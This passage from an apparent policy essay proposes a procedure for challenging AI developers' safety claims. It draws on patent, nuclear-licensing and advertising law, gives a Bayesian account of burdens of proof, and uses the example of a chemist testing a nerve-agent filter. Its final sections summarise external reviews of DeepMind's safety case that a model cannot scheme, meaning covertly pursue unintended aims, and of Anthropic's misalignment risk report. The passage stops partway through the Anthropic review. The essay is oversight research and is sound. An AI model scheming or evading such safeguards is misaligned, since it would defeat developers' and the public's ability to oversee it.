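By law, institution decisions are "final and nonappealable". Companies whose challenges the office had refused to hear asked the Federal Circuit for mandamus, a court order telling an official to act. The court rejected every petition between November 2025 and March 2026, according to Fish & Richardson's *Federal Circuit Denies All Mandamus Petitions Challenging Discretionary Denial Policies*. The court reasoned that nobody has a constitutional right to an IPR. In Volkswagen's case, it compared a refusal to a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges.

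In the Cambridge case, the judges expressly left open whether the law allows refusals based on settled expectations. In February 2026, the court held that the Director did not need to consult the public before issuing instructions on refusals. According to Knobbe Martens' *Challenged Director to PTAB Instructions Did Not Require Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, the court reasoned that a refusal does not change a challenger's legal rights.

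Google and Kahoot!, a maker of quiz software, have asked the Supreme Court to take up the question. Kahoot! says the office refused its petition because the patent was more than six years old, even though the patent was less than six years old when Kahoot! filed (Kahoot!, 2026). The Court asked the government to respond to Google's petition (Office of the Solicitor General, 2026).

### The return to judges and the proposed rule

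Since 16 November 2026, judges have again decided whether a petition is likely enough to succeed, though the Director still decides first whether to refuse it on discretionary grounds. Squires and Duffy now write that any perception of self-interest among the judges "has no basis in fact or reality", but they have kept the judges who institute a case off the panel that then tries it.

A permanent rule may make IPRs harder to obtain again. In October 2025 the office proposed to bar any IPR against claims that had already survived a similar challenge elsewhere, or where a court would probably rule first. Petitioners would also have to give up the same kinds of argument in court. They could get around some of these bars only by showing "extraordinary circumstances". The office received more than 11,000 comments and sent a final version to the White House for review on 22 July 2026, according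 to Fish & Richardson's *USPTO’s Proposed IPR Institution Rule Advances to Final Review*. In mid-October, supporters were still pressing the administration to finalise it (IPWatchdog's *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes* (2026)).

Most of the trouble came from the discretionary power rather than the "reasonable likelihood" test. A designer can require challengers to provide some evidence up front without letting an official refuse good challenges for other reasons.

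### Contentions in nuclear licensing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) screens outsiders' challenges to companies' safety claims. When a company applies for a reactor licence, the NRC invites requests for a hearing, usually with a 60-day deadline. Anyone requesting a hearing must show a personal stake, and living within about 50 miles of the reactor is normally enough. They must also submit at least one admissible "contention", a specific objection to the application.

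Under the NRC's rules, a contention must:

- state the specific issue of law or fact;
- explain briefly the basis for the objection;
- fall within the scope of the licensing case;
- matter to a finding that the NRC has to make;
- give supporting facts or expert opinion, with references;
- identify the disputed part of the application and show a genuine dispute with the applicant.

A contention that fails any of these requirements is inadmissible, but the person filing it doesn't have to prove it at this stage or show that it will probably succeed. The NRC tightened the rules in 1989 because its licensing boards had been admitting contentions based on little more than speculation. Opponents argued that the new rules required challengers to produce evidence before they could see the company's documents. A federal appeals court upheld the rules in 1990.

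Contentions fared very differently in two large cases. In 2008, a board admitted 15 of more than 150 contentions against renewing the licences of the Indian Point reactors near New York City. In 2009, boards admitted about 300 contentions against the planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain. Most came from the state of Nevada, which had spent years preparing its case with its own lawyers and scientists. Neither case is typical, so they don't give a general admission rate, but they suggest that money and preparation help a great deal, even under a formally neutral rule.

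The Indian Point case moved slowly despite a strict test for admitting contentions. The first hearing began in October 2012, more than four years after the board had admitted them. An AI procedure would need a deadline for the ruling as well as an admission test.

Unlike the US patent office, the NRC lets a person whose entire hearing request was rejected by a board appeal to the commissioners, who check the board's reading of the rules.

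### An admission test for AI claims

The contention rule suits AI claims better than either of the patent screening tests. A purely formal check would admit any challenge with a completed form, and AI tools can now complete thousands of forms. Screening challenges by their predicted success would be unfair when the developer holds most of the evidence, because the gatekeeper would be judging only the challenger's side of the case.

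A challenger should have to identify an entry in the claim register, say which part of it is wrong, supply some evidence, and explain why that evidence would change the result if it held up. Suppose the chemist sent 300 requests and judged that 60 replies gave usable help. At a 99% block rate, she should have got about three. Her challenge passes screening even though independent chemists might later find errors in many of the replies.

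A challenge that reports a single usable answer to a single request would fail screening, because a filter that blocks 99% of requests still lets some through. An article arguing that safety filters never work would also fail if it gave no evidence about this one. A good challenge can also fail because its author has never written one before, so the gatekeeper should tell the challenger what is missing and allow one correction within ten days.

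A decision-maker should be able to refuse a challenge that meets the test only on a short, fixed list of grounds. These might be that the challenge repeats a pending or decided one without new evidence, or that the developer has already publicly withdrawn the claim as wrong. The decision-maker should not be able to refuse because it disapproves of the challenger or because the developer is important to the national economy.

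Discretion is useful when an office has more cases than it can hear. The office should queue challenges by published priorities, such as the severity of the harm if the claim is false, so that less urgent challenges wait instead of being dropped. Every refusal should come with reasons, and the challenger should be able to ask a different member of the deciding body to review it. Once a challenge is accepted, its acceptance should be reversed only if new evidence proves that the challenger deceived the gatekeeper.

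### Who should decide

A designer has four main candidates for the job of ruling on AI claims.

| Decision-maker | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Good on law and procedure, but may struggle to match developers' salaries | Free of developers' money, but exposed to political pressure | Often slow, though it can compel answers |
| Standing expert panel | Can draw on chemists, security specialists and statisticians as needed | Good if members have fixed terms and disclose their interests | Quick if members reserve time for cases |
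| Licensed verification body | Strong on testing | Weak if it wants developers as clients | Quick, with staff and equipment in place |
| Panel funded by developers | Can afford the best people | Depends on who appoints members and controls the money | Quick if developers cooperate |

A regulator has the strongest legal powers, but the American patent system shows how much one appointed official can change without new legislation. Political pressure may be greater when a government hopes the company concerned will build data centres at home.

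Licensed verification bodies of the kind the 2026 audit laws prepare for would have the best testing equipment, but their judgment could be compromised if the developers they check also choose and pay them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit.

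The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of payment. It also concerned smoke and wastewater, which are easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. Still, a verification body that ruled against developers while competing for their business would face the incentives the researchers removed.

An industry-funded body can still issue useful rulings. In the United States, companies challenge each other's advertising before the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body funded by business. It asks the advertiser to substantiate the disputed claim and publishes its conclusions. Its fast track for simple disputes aims for a decision within 20 business days. Taking part is voluntary, but if an advertiser refuses, the division can refer it to the Federal Trade Commission. A panel funded by AI developers would need a similar regulator to refer developers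 to, since a developer with a bad case could otherwise decline to answer.

A standing expert panel is the best choice if a government creates the procedure by law. NRC licensing boards usually combine one lawyer with two technical experts, and an AI panel could also mix the two. The chemist's case might go to a lawyer, a chemist and a statistician, while a dispute about the wording of a safety framework might need two lawyers and an engineer. The regulator would provide staff, compel evidence and enforce rulings, but would have no vote.

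The hardest part will be keeping the panel independent, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, hold shares in one or hope for a job at one. Members should declare these interests publicly and stay out of cases that involve a recent employer or its direct rivals. This requires a large pool, perhaps 40 to 60 part-time members, with cases assigned at random among those who have no conflict.

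A laboratory that wants a procedure before any law exists could begin with a developer-funded panel. It should put several years' funding in a trust it cannot withdraw from, let outsiders appoint the members and promise in advance to publish every ruling. This would be better than the laboratory judging complaints about itself, though not as good as a statutory panel.

### Whether the first reviewer or the gatekeeper may sit

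At the European Patent Office, at least two of the three examiners in an opposition division must have had no part in granting the patent. The third may have worked on it but cannot chair the division. An examiner who already knows the file saves time but may want to defend the decision to grant.

There is evidence that who decides a challenge affects the outcome. Gaessler, Harhoff and Sorg (2019), in *Bargaining Failure and Freedom to Operate*, found that the European Patent Office was less likely to invalidate a patent when the original examiner sat in the opposition division, the panel that decides challenges to granted patents. The examiner's participation depended partly on how many colleagues in the same field were available, so the difference is unlikely to come only from examiners sitting on cases with stronger patents.

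For AI claims, the nearest equivalent to a patent examiner is the auditor or government institute that reviewed the model before release. It would have more to lose than an examiner, because it could lose clients or credibility if the panel ruled that it had missed a serious fault. It should give the panel its file and answer questions, but it should not vote.

Different people should screen challenges and decide them too, although the case for this is weaker. The Federal Circuit held in 2016 that the same American judges could decide both whether to institute a review and its final result. A panel that has read the petition already knows the dispute, and Squires himself came to reject the suspicion that judges were creating work for themselves. But a person who has said in writing that a challenge looks promising may find it harder to reject later. Separation is easy under a contention test,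 because one panel member can screen a challenge in a day or two and three others can decide it.

### Fees and time limits

A fee discourages weak challenges, but it also discourages strong ones from people with little money. The US fee of $51,875 for an ordinary IPR is more than twice the $20,000 that the chemist's whole challenge might cost. The EPO's €880 fee would add little to her costs.

A filing fee screens out weak challenges better if it is refunded on admission, because otherwise strong and weak challengers pay the same. With a $500 refundable fee, a challenger with a 90% chance of admission expects to lose $50, while one with a 5% chance expects to lose $475. Someone who used an AI tool to file 1,000 of these weaker challenges would expect to lose about $475,000.

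Researchers, nonprofits and private individuals should therefore pay a fee of $200 to $1,000, refunded if their challenge is admitted, and anyone who cannot afford it should be able to request a waiver. Companies with a commercial interest should pay a nonrefundable $5,000 to $25,000, because they stand to gain from a rival's correction and the fee is small compared with the cost of testing a frontier model. The levy that reimburses challengers could also cover the remaining costs, so the decision-maker would not depend on fees.

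The time limits have to fit claims that expire after six months. In an IPR, the owner's response and the institution decision alone can take that long. Adjudication of British construction disputes is much faster. The adjudicator normally has 28 days from the referral to decide, and the loser usually has to comply even if it plans to contest the result later.

| Step | Recommended limit | Reason |
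|---|---|---|
| Filing | While the register entry is live and for 90 days after it expires | Users may discover a fault late, and a developer should not escape by replacing the model |
| Developer's first reply | 10 to 14 days | The developer should already have its evidence to hand |
| Decision on admission | 21 to 30 days after filing | The gatekeeper checks only four requirements |
| Request to review a refusal | 14 days | A second panel member can read the same short file |
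| Ruling that depends only on published text | 30 days after admission | Nobody has to run new tests |
| Ruling that needs new tests or confidential records | 60 to 90 days after admission | Experts need time to test and both sides need time to respond |

The chemist's case would fit within the longest of these limits. If a new test of 2,000 requests produced 300 replies that needed close reading, at 15 minutes per reply, the three independent chemists would each need 75 hours, or about two working weeks. That would leave time to set up the test and argue about the results. The chemist who filed the challenge could have a ruling within four months of filing, while the claim she disputed might still be in force.

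Missing a deadline should also have consequences. A challenge should go forward automatically if the gatekeeper misses the admission date, and a developer that fails to reply should lose its chance to argue against admission. The panel should be able to extend the deadline for its final ruling once, by up to 30 days, if it publishes its reasons. Until the panel rules, the register should mark the claim as under challenge, so that a customer or minister who looks it up knows that somebody has produced evidence against it.

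## Setting the burden of proof

After hearing the chemist and the developer, a panel may still not know whether the filter blocks 99% of requests for help with a nerve agent. The burden of proof determines which side loses in that case, and the standard of proof determines how sure the panel must be before it rules for the side that carries the burden. American courts, the US patent office and the European Patent Office hear similar arguments about patents but do not all apply the same burden and standard.

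### Producing evidence and persuading the panel

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The duty to produce evidence requires a party to present enough of it to avoid losing by default. The duty to persuade requires the party to convince the decision-maker to the applicable standard. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, notes that legal scholars have written more about the first duty than about how demanding the second should be.

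In December 2024, a European Patent Office board decided who had to prove a patent owner's claim that its invention had a technical advantage over earlier products. The owner argued that the opponent had to prove the advantage did not exist. According to the Office's *Abstract on Article 117 EPC for the decision T0449/23 of 12.12.2024*, the board placed the burden on the owner because the owner's case depended on the advantage. It also found that a sentence in the patent asserting the advantage was not evidence.

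In the board's view, the duty to persuade stays with the same party throughout. But once that party has produced convincing evidence, the other side must answer with evidence of its own or risk losing. That evidence only has to raise well-supported doubts.

By the same reasoning, a developer that relies on the 99% figure would have to prove it, and the system card containing the figure would not count as proof. The chemist has already produced some evidence to get her challenge admitted, but the procedure's designer still has to decide who must produce evidence after that and who must persuade.

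### The rules in patent cases

US courts set the hardest test for challengers. In 2007 the software company i4i sued Microsoft, alleging that some versions of Word infringed its patent on a way of editing documents. Microsoft replied that the patent was invalid because i4i had sold the same invention in an earlier program, S4, more than a year before applying for the patent. Both sides agreed that i4i had sold S4, but they disagreed about whether it worked in the patented way. Its source code, which could have settled the question, no longer existed. S4's inventors, who were also the inventors named on the patent, testified that S4 did not work that way. The jury believed i4i and awarded it $200 million, according to *Microsoft v. i4i* (2011), a commentary by the law firm Jones Day.

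The Federal Circuit accepted that the missing code was not Microsoft's fault, but held that Microsoft still had to prove its case by "clear and convincing" evidence. This standard lies between "more likely than not" and the "beyond a reasonable doubt" used in criminal trials. In June 2011 the Supreme Court agreed, 8 to 0. The Patent Act of 1952 says that a patent "shall be presumed valid", and the Court held that this phrase included the higher standard of proof that earlier judges had attached to it.

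Microsoft had also asked for a lower standard for evidence that the patent office never saw. The justices refused, but said such evidence may carry more weight and that a judge may tell the jury so.

In an IPR, the petitioner also carries the burden, but only has to show that a claim is more likely than not unpatentable. If the evidence makes it 60% likely that the old catalogue shows the patented cup, the patent board should cancel the claim, while a court should uphold it. C4IP complains that owners therefore have to argue about the same documents twice, under two standards, without contradicting themselves.

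The European Patent Office usually accepts whichever version of the facts is more likely, and each party has to prove the facts it asserts, according to the office's *Apportioning the burden of proof*. The opponent therefore starts with the burden. How easily the opponent can shift it to the patent owner depends partly on how much the owner has disclosed.

A European patent must explain the invention well enough for a skilled reader to make it, and the boards of the European Patent Office (EPO) presume that it does. The EPO's *Evidence* explains that this presumption is weak if the patent gives no information about how to put a feature into practice. Suppose the cup patent states that the valve closes within a hundredth of a second but doesn't explain how. An opponent can argue plausibly that an ordinary engineer would not know how to build such a valve, and the owner must then prove that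 one would. The EPO's *Sufficiency of disclosure* describes a case in which the claim contradicted itself and the opponent could shift the burden without further experiments.

Opponents face a stricter test when they alone hold the evidence. If an opponent says it sold the same product before the patent application, the boards of the European Patent Office (EPO) have traditionally required it to prove the sale "up to the hilt". The EPO's *Evidence within the sphere of the opponent* describes a case in which an opponent relied on its own employee's analysis of earlier products. The patent owner doubted the measurements and asked for the products to run its own tests. The opponent did not supply them, and the board found its allegation unproven. The chemist should expect the same result if she refuses to hand over her requests and the model's replies.

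The boards disagree about whether a granted patent is still presumed valid once somebody opposes it. A 2025 decision held that it is not, and that a board should not uphold a patent merely because the board is in doubt. Just Patent Law's *T 0733/23* (2025), a blog post that quotes the decision, also lists earlier decisions that gave the owner the benefit of the doubt.

The board in that 2025 case also said that if one party controls the records and leaves gaps, the gaps count against it, because they suggest that it kept them poorly, withheld something or did not search very hard. On that reasoning, the loss of S4's source code might have counted against i4i, which had sold the program, more than against Microsoft. Other EPO decisions hold that easier access to evidence does not change who has to prove a fact.

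### Whether a published claim deserves a presumption

The main argument for presuming a patent valid is that an expert has already checked it. A second check costs money, and a less expert court may replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *Aligning Patent Presumptions with the Reality of Patent Review*, Lichtman (2006) adds a second argument that drug companies often make: a company will spend more on developing an invention if it expects the patent to survive.

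Lichtman, a law professor, accepts both arguments in principle but thinks they have little force in practice. American examiners had an average of 16 to 17 hours per application, often spread over three or four years. They also reviewed applications before experts or customers had formed a view of the invention.

*Rethinking Patent Law's Presumption of Validity* (Lichtman and Lemley, 2007) proposes a weak presumption for every new patent and a strong one for patents that have been through an intensive review. In Lichtman's earlier version, applicants could choose to pay for such a review. Courts would defer more to a review that included an opponent, because opponents are good at finding contrary evidence. According to the patent law blog Written Description, 37 professors similarly argued in the i4i case that the high standard of proof should apply only to issues the patent office had considered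 on the record. The Supreme Court left any such change to Congress.

The panel should not presume that an unexamined AI claim is true or that it is false. No outside expert has checked the claim, so the panel has no earlier judgment to respect. The argument that a presumption protects the developer's investment is also weak, because a developer that has to correct a sentence can still sell its model.

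An audited claim deserves more trust on the points the auditor checked. If an auditor sent the 2,000 test requests itself and counted 12 usable replies, the panel should want strong evidence before doubting the count. But the audit should carry no weight on whether the requests resembled those of a determined attacker if the auditor never considered that question. This rule would also give developers a reason to pay for thorough audits.

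### How strong the evidence has to be

Suppose that 30% of challenged AI claims are unsound. The percentages in this example are invented, because nobody has the data to estimate them. Before it hears any evidence, a panel should put the odds that a claim is unsound at 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Bayes' rule says how evidence should change those odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the claim is unsound ÷ chance of this evidence if it is sound)

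The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A 50% probability means odds of 1, so the evidence must be about 2.3 times (1 ÷ 0.43) as likely if the claim is unsound as if it is sound. A 75% probability means odds of 3, which requires a ratio of 7. Courts have not agreed on a percentage for "clear and convincing", but 75% is a reasonable illustration.

| Share of challenged claims that are unsound | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Ratio needed to reach 75% |
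|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 27 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 7 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 |

The chemist got 60 usable answers from 300 requests. A filter that fails 1% of the time would almost never let that many through by chance, but the developer can still argue that she tested an old version, that her requests fall outside the claim or that she mistook useless answers for usable ones.

Suppose testers like her report such a result for 80% of unsound claims but, because of mistakes like these, also for 40% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is then only 2, which raises the probability that the claim is unsound from 30% to 46%, so she meets neither standard.

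Sending 3,000 requests instead of 300 would not help much, because the same mistakes could affect all of them. If testers report a damaging result for a fraction *f* of sound claims, the ratio cannot exceed 1/*f*, even if they catch every unsound claim. A ratio of 7 therefore requires *f* to be at most about 14%. The chemist can reduce *f* by recording the version number and asking independent chemists to read the replies. A claim register with fixed test conditions would also help. But she cannot find out from outside which requests the developer used or how it counted blocks.

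Suppose the panel obtains the developer's files and finds that its "disguised" requests barely hid their purpose. If 60% of unsound claims have such a flaw and 15% of sound ones do, this finding has a ratio of 4. If it is also independent of the chemist's own result, the two together have a ratio of 8, and the probability that the claim is unsound is 77%, so she now meets both standards.

A refusal to hand over files can be just as informative if the developer has a duty to produce them. Suppose developers would refuse an order to produce their files in 50% of cases where the claim is unsound and only 5% where it is sound. A refusal is then 10 times as likely when the claim is unsound, and together with the chemist's result it raises the probability that the claim is unsound to about 90%. Without that duty, developers with sound claims would often withhold their files too, and the panel could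 infer very little from a refusal.

When the standard is "more likely than not", moving the burden of persuasion changes the outcome only if the panel finds the two sides evenly matched. At a 46% probability that the claim is unsound, the developer would win even if it carried the burden, because the claim is still more likely sound than unsound. The placement matters far more at the 75% standard. A challenger with the burden would have to raise the probability that the claim is unsound above 75%, while a developer with the burden would have to bring it below 25%. Whoever carried the burden would lose every case in between.

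### What losing does to later claims

The easier it is for challengers to win, the more weak claims will be overturned. People might respond by making better claims, or only by making fewer. The best causal evidence comes from *The disciplinary effect of post-grant review* (Nagler and Sorg, 2020), which examines what inventors filed after losing a patent opposition at the European Patent Office.

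A simple comparison of inventors who won and lost oppositions would be misleading, because an inventor who has turned to minor improvements, for example, may both file more applications and lose more oppositions. Nagler and Sorg therefore relied on a nearly random factor, whether the original examiner sits in the opposition division. The examiner's presence makes a patent about six percentage points less likely to be invalidated, so some inventors lost patents that they would have kept before a different panel.

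The working-paper version, Nagler and Sorg (2019), covers 65,415 inventors and 29,009 oppositions filed between 1994 and 2010. It follows the inventors for ten years before and after the first decision and counts both revoked and narrowed patents as losses. Inventors who lost filed about half an application a year fewer (around 20%) than they otherwise would have.

The entire fall was in applications for which EPO searchers had found earlier documents that threatened the invention's novelty or inventive step. Applications without such documents rose slightly. Filings through national offices or the international system did not increase significantly, so the inventors do not seem to have filed elsewhere instead.

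The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The 95% confidence interval for the estimated fall of half an application runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. Inventors in the sample averaged only 0.58 applications a year before the decision, so a fall of half an application would be far more than 20% for most of them. The 20% figure appears to come from a separate calculation on a logarithmic scale.

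Nagler and Sorg doubt that inventors were keeping their inventions secret instead of patenting them, because secrecy is most valuable for large advances and the fall was in applications close to earlier work. But they could not observe inventions that nobody tried to patent. Similar behaviour is the main worry for AI, since a developer might keep running a test but stop publishing the score.

The study also measures the effect of losing a case rather than the effect of a burden rule. The two are related because a lighter burden on challengers would change the outcome of borderline cases like those in the study. But a rule also influences people who never face a challenge, and the study does not measure their response.

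There appears to be no comparable causal evidence on how IPR changed patent drafting. Such evidence would be hard to produce because IPR became available against existing patents of all ages on the same day in September 2012, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Six months later the United States changed its rule on which of two rival inventors gets the patent, and in 2014 the Supreme Court tightened the law on both software patents and unclear claims. If applicants have written narrower claims since 2012, any of these changes could be the reason. There is no evidence yet for AI claims, because there has been no challenge procedure to study.

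### Advertisers must have proof first

The FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it, whether or not anyone complains. An advertiser that guesses can break this rule even if the claim turns out to be true.

What counts as a reasonable basis depends partly on the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect. A company that says "tests prove" its product works must have such tests.

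If the FTC sues, courts require the company to produce the evidence it relied on and the FTC to show that this evidence was inadequate. A competitor that sues under federal false-advertising law has a harder task, because it generally has to prove that the claim is false. European Union law lets courts and authorities demand evidence for a factual advertising claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the advertiser does not supply enough.

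In April 2025 the National Advertising Division, the business-funded body that reviews American advertising, recommended that Apple change or drop its claim that Apple Intelligence features were "available now". Some of them, including a more capable version of the Siri assistant, were not available when the iPhone 16 went on sale, and the division found that Apple's disclosures did not make this clear enough.

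In June the division reviewed Microsoft's claim that between 67% and 75% of users of its Copilot assistant said they were more productive. The division concluded that Microsoft's supporting study measured how productive people felt, which was not good evidence that they got more done. Apple and Microsoft each disagreed with some of the findings but agreed to follow the recommendations.

In both cases the division could compare the company's claims with its evidence without an outsider running a test. This approach works well when a company has no evidence or has measured the wrong thing. It would not be enough in the chemist's case, because the developer did test 2,000 requests and the dispute is about whether that test was realistic. Advertisers also have a strong commercial reason to keep making claims, whereas a developer loses little by leaving a figure out of a system card.

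### The risk of silence and vagueness

Kaplow describes the choice of standard as a trade-off between deterring harm and chilling useful activity. If a tribunal needs little evidence to find someone liable, more wrongdoers expect punishment and fewer people do harm, but more innocent people also expect it and some give up useful activities. Kaplow would require little evidence where the harm is extreme and easy to deter and little useful activity is at risk, and strong evidence where the reverse is true. A false AI safety claim could contribute to a catastrophe, which favors requiring little evidence, but true claims are valuable and developers can easily stop making them, which favors requiring strong evidence.

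Suppose a developer expects a 20% chance that someone will challenge a precise safety figure. Defending the figure would cost $100,000, and losing the challenge would cost another $2 million in business. If the figure is sound and the developer has a 10% chance of losing, the expected cost of publishing it is 0.2 × ($100,000 + 0.1 × $2 million) = $60,000. If the figure is unsound and the chance of losing is 70%, the expected cost is $300,000.

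A developer that expects $200,000 in goodwill from a figure will publish it if it is sound and drop it if it is not, as intended. If the goodwill is worth only $50,000, the developer will not publish even a sound figure. A harsher rule could also deter developers from publishing sound figures. If it raised the chance of wrongly losing a challenge from 10% to 50%, publishing a sound figure would cost $220,000, more than the $200,000 it would bring in.

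Legislators can make publication compulsory so that developers don't avoid challenges by publishing nothing. SB 53 already requires summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, and a regulator could also require figures on particular safeguards. A developer would then have to weigh the risk of a challenge against the penalty for not publishing.

Compulsory publication does not prevent vague wording, so the law would also have to require the details found in a register entry and allow objections to unclear claims.

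The EPO's weak presumption suggests a further remedy. The less a developer discloses about its test, the less evidence a challenger should need before the developer has to answer. A developer that described its 2,000 requests in detail would be harder to challenge than one that published only the 99% figure, so developers would have a reason to be precise. They might still claim 95% where their tests support 99%. Readers would then lose some information but would be less likely to trust the filter too much.

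The standard can also depend on what the ruling does. Kaplow compares decisions about future conduct, such as whether to approve a drug, to choosing a medical treatment. A doctor considers both how likely the patient is to have the disease and how much harm each mistake would do. Correcting a safety figure is similar, because customers and ministers will keep relying on whatever the register shows. If leaving a false claim in place does harm *L* and correcting a true one does harm *W*, the panel should order a correction when the probability that the claim is false exceeds *W* ÷ (*W* + *L*). This threshold is 50% when the two mistakes are equally harmful, and 25% when leaving a false claim in place is three times as harmful as correcting a true one.

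"More likely than not" is a better standard for corrections than a 25% threshold, which would be hard to defend in public because the panel would sometimes order a developer to correct a claim that was probably true. If the procedure can lead to fines, the panel should require clear and convincing evidence before imposing one. Much of a fine's effect is on other developers, and a wrongful fine could scare many of them out of publishing.

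### Three burden rules for AI claims

| Rule | Who must produce evidence | Who loses if the panel cannot decide | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger proves the claim false, as in IPR | Mainly the challenger | Challenger | Developers risk least by publishing | Rewards a developer that withholds or loses its records |
| Burden shifts after serious doubt, as in some European cases | Challenger first, then developer | Developer, once there is serious doubt | The developer must explain evidence that only it holds | The parties may argue about what counts as serious doubt |
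| Developer proves the claim true from the start, going further than advertising law | Developer | Developer | Outsiders can win without internal evidence | Strongest pressure to publish less, and weak challenges cost developers more |

The shifting rule is the best choice for AI claims, but it should also require, as advertising law does, that the developer already have its evidence when it publishes. Once the panel admits a challenge, the developer hands over that evidence. If it has none, the panel should rule the claim unsupported, even if the developer offers to run a test.

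If the developer does have evidence, the panel asks whether the challenger has raised serious doubt based on facts that others can check. The chemist would meet this test if she supplied her requests and the replies, and independent chemists confirmed a good sample of them. The developer would then have to show that its claim was more likely true than false. If it had deleted its test records, it would probably lose, whereas Microsoft, the challenger, lost its case over a missing program that i4i had sold. Developers should therefore keep their evidence until the filing period ends and the panel has decided any pending case.

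The grounds for serious doubt would differ for other kinds of claim. If a developer claims to have completed every required test, a challenger might point out that the system card reports only five of the six tests in the safety framework. The developer could end that dispute quickly by producing the sixth result.

A developer would struggle to prove to any standard that the risk of catastrophe is "very low". The panel should ask instead whether the developer's evidence and reasoning support the words it chose. If not, the developer should have to publish a weaker claim that its evidence does support.

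## Giving challengers access to evidence

A single old catalogue can be enough to invalidate a patent, and anyone who finds it can file it. The chemist has no evidence that decisive, because her 60 usable answers show only how the model responded to her own requests, and the developer holds the records of its test. Once the panel admits her challenge, it must decide who may see those records and on what terms.

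### Discovery in inter partes review

Discovery, the exchange of evidence between opponents, can cost millions of dollars in an American patent lawsuit, and Congress limited it in inter partes review (IPR). Each party must supply the exhibits it cites, let the other side question any witness whose written statement it uses, and hand over information that contradicts a position it has taken.

A party that wants anything more needs its opponent's agreement or an order from the patent board, which must find the material "necessary in the interest of justice". The board listed five factors when it refused such a request from Cuozzo Speed Technologies in a 2013 dispute with Garmin. The party asking must already have some evidence that the search will find something useful, and must be unable to get the information another way. The request must be clear, not too burdensome, and not a way to learn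 the opponent's legal arguments early.

These limits have little effect on most patent challengers, who rely on public documents. They would keep the chemist from getting the evidence she needs. She has reason to suspect that the developer's test was too easy, but she can't show what is in a file she has never seen. An AI procedure should therefore drop the first factor and automatically give her the records behind the disputed claim. The duty to hand over contradictory information is worth copying. If the developer ran a second test and got 94%, it would have to disclose that result even if she didn't know the test existed.

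IPR files are public by default. A party that wants to keep something secret must show good cause and file a redacted version for the public. The board can then issue a protective order, which limits who may read the material. Under its standard order, an outside expert must certify that they do not work for a competitor on the subject in dispute. Sealed material ordinarily becomes public 45 days after the case ends unless a party asks the board to remove it from the file. That default is reasonable for sales figures, but instructions for making a nerve agent should stay sealed.

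### DeepMind's safety case, reviewed from the published text

Outsiders can sometimes do a lot without confidential records. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by "scheming", which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both great skill at stealth and awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests on simpler stand-in tasks showed Gemini fell short.

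*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes a review of this argument from outside the company. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise relied on public documents.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, built its own model of the system, and worked out several ways an AI model used inside the company might cause serious harm. Some members weighed the test evidence, and others looked for counterexamples to the underlying theory. Finally, the team developed three arguments for the opposite conclusion.

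Much of what they found was missing information:

- They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.
- DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so they had to choose a definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident.
- The "AI model" might have been the language model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails.
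- "Internal deployment" might have meant a few teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
- DeepMind had not explained which changes in the model's behaviour would make the case invalid.

A claim register would have required most of these details before anyone began a review. Without them, the reviewers spent part of their time working out what DeepMind had claimed.

They could also challenge DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had said that threat modelling and examples supported this premise, but Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat model or worked example in the paper. They pointed to CrowdStrike, a security firm whose faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a bad software release. Both events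 were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Still, the CrowdStrike case shows that one mistaken change can do enormous damage without stealth.

The reviewers could not establish that DeepMind was wrong to conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of severe harm, and the conclusion may have been correct. DeepMind had released its tests, which helped, but the reviewers never saw a formal hazard analysis, if DeepMind carried one out.

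The team recommends that reviewers obtain the purpose of the case, a definition of the safety property, models of the system and its surroundings, the period of validity and the hazard analysis. It also recommends that reviewers do their own risk analysis and list every doubt they have about each step. The team was less enthusiastic about using formal confirmation theory to weigh the evidence. The two members who tried it found that it helped their thinking, but they could not use the results directly.

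A challenge panel could carry out a review of this size. Six people working one day a week for 13 weeks put in 78 days of work, which they could finish in under three weeks working full time. Most challenges would need less work, because the challenger disputes only one weak part of the safety case.

### Anthropic's risk report, reviewed from the internal version

METR had more access when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divided the argument into eight main claims. One was that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, and others concerned how likely the models were to be misaligned and whether safeguards would limit the damage if they were.

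*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's October assessment of the argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions after Anthropic commented.

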